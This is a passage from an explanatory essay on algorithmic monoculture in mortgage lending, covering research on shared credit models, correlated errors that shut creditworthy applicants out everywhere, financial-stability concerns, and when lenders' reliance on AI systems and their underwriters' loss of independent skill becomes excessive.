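The shared model is more accurate at every lender, but it leaves 50 times as many creditworthy people unable to get a loan anywhere as separate models do. With separate models, creditworthy people refused by one lender have another chance at the next, but so do applicants who can't repay and keep applying until some lender approves them by mistake. The benefit of separate models also depends on people applying again. If everyone gave up after one refusal, the shared model would be better for creditworthy applicants too.

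Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can hurt decision-makers as well as applicants. Their decisions as a group can get worse even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one of them. An intuitive explanation is that a second opinion from the same algorithm adds no information. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that advice to "try another place" protects applicants much less when errors are correlated. It looks for ways to train several accurate models on a single dataset so that they don't all fail the same person.

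Other theoretical work finds less cause for concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the total loss in a hiring market where employers follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But a small total loss can still be severe for the few people who bear it.

*Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that closer agreement between decision-makers makes the overall outcome more efficient, but may increase inequality if they agree more closely about one group than another. This could easily happen in mortgage lending, for example if lenders judged recent immigrants mainly by one credit score but considered savings, employers and past accounts for everyone else. Immigrants would then in effect get one chance at a loan, while other applicants got several.

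The strongest defence of sharing is Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). Raghavan was one of the two researchers behind the 2021 result. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people will be excluded everywhere. They argue that one system can combine all the algorithms that separate decision-makers would have used. This combination, called an ensemble, can do at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better.

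For mortgages, this shows that the number of systems matters less than the variety of information and methods inside them. An ensemble could send an applicant to an underwriter whenever one of its models would approve her and the others wouldn't. But somebody has to keep developing the different models, and a company with most of the market has little reason to pay for three when customers will accept one. The ensemble would also still be a single system, so a lender that switched it off would still have to replace the supplier.

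Financial regulators also worry that lenders may all react in the same way at once. If a shared model raised its estimate of default risk in one region, most lenders would lend less there, house prices could fall, and the fall would make the next loans look riskier. The Financial Stability Board lists such correlated behaviour among the risks of relying on common models, data or infrastructure. Its 2025 report noted that there was still little evidence of AI having this effect on financial markets, and that few authorities collected data on it.

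### When does reliance become excessive?

Even a lender that follows 97% of a system's recommendations may be right to do so if it could find the system's mistakes and switch to another system, and if the applicants it refuses could try other lenders. No authority has set a limit for any of these three conditions. The Financial Stability Board describes its 12 sound practices as a menu for firms, not an international standard.

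Reliance is excessive when people can no longer notice the system's errors. This would undermine most other measures of human control, because catch rates and appeal reach depend on a panel of experienced underwriters. If the panel's members learned the job by watching the AI, they may not recognise its errors, and the lender would then measure an error rate that is too low. A lender should therefore keep some underwriters who regularly decide real files without the AI, and choose its panel from them.

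Dependence is also excessive when no alternatives remain. A lender can have a long exit gap for years without harm, but it has little bargaining power if the supplier raises its prices or refuses to correct a fault. The warning signs are a rising no-alternative share, manual procedures that nobody has used for a year, and a second supplier that appears only in the contingency plan.

Applicants suffer most when they have nowhere else to apply. American lenders made 1.08 million home-purchase loans to people with credit scores from 601 to 660 in 2000, but 293,000 in 2024, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew blames tight lending standards, which lenders, loan buyers and federal agencies apply partly through the shared systems. Those standards have also helped keep defaults very low, so many of the missing loans may have been risky. But a creditworthy person in that group now has fewer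 lenders to turn to if one makes a mistake.

The harm from a lender's mistakes can grow even if the number of mistakes doesn't. Suppose 200 of the 267 people the invented lender wrongly refuses in a month find a similar loan elsewhere, leaving 67 without one. If the other lenders then adopt the same model and only 60 find a loan, 207 go without. The invented lender's error rate, catch rate and appeal reach would not change.
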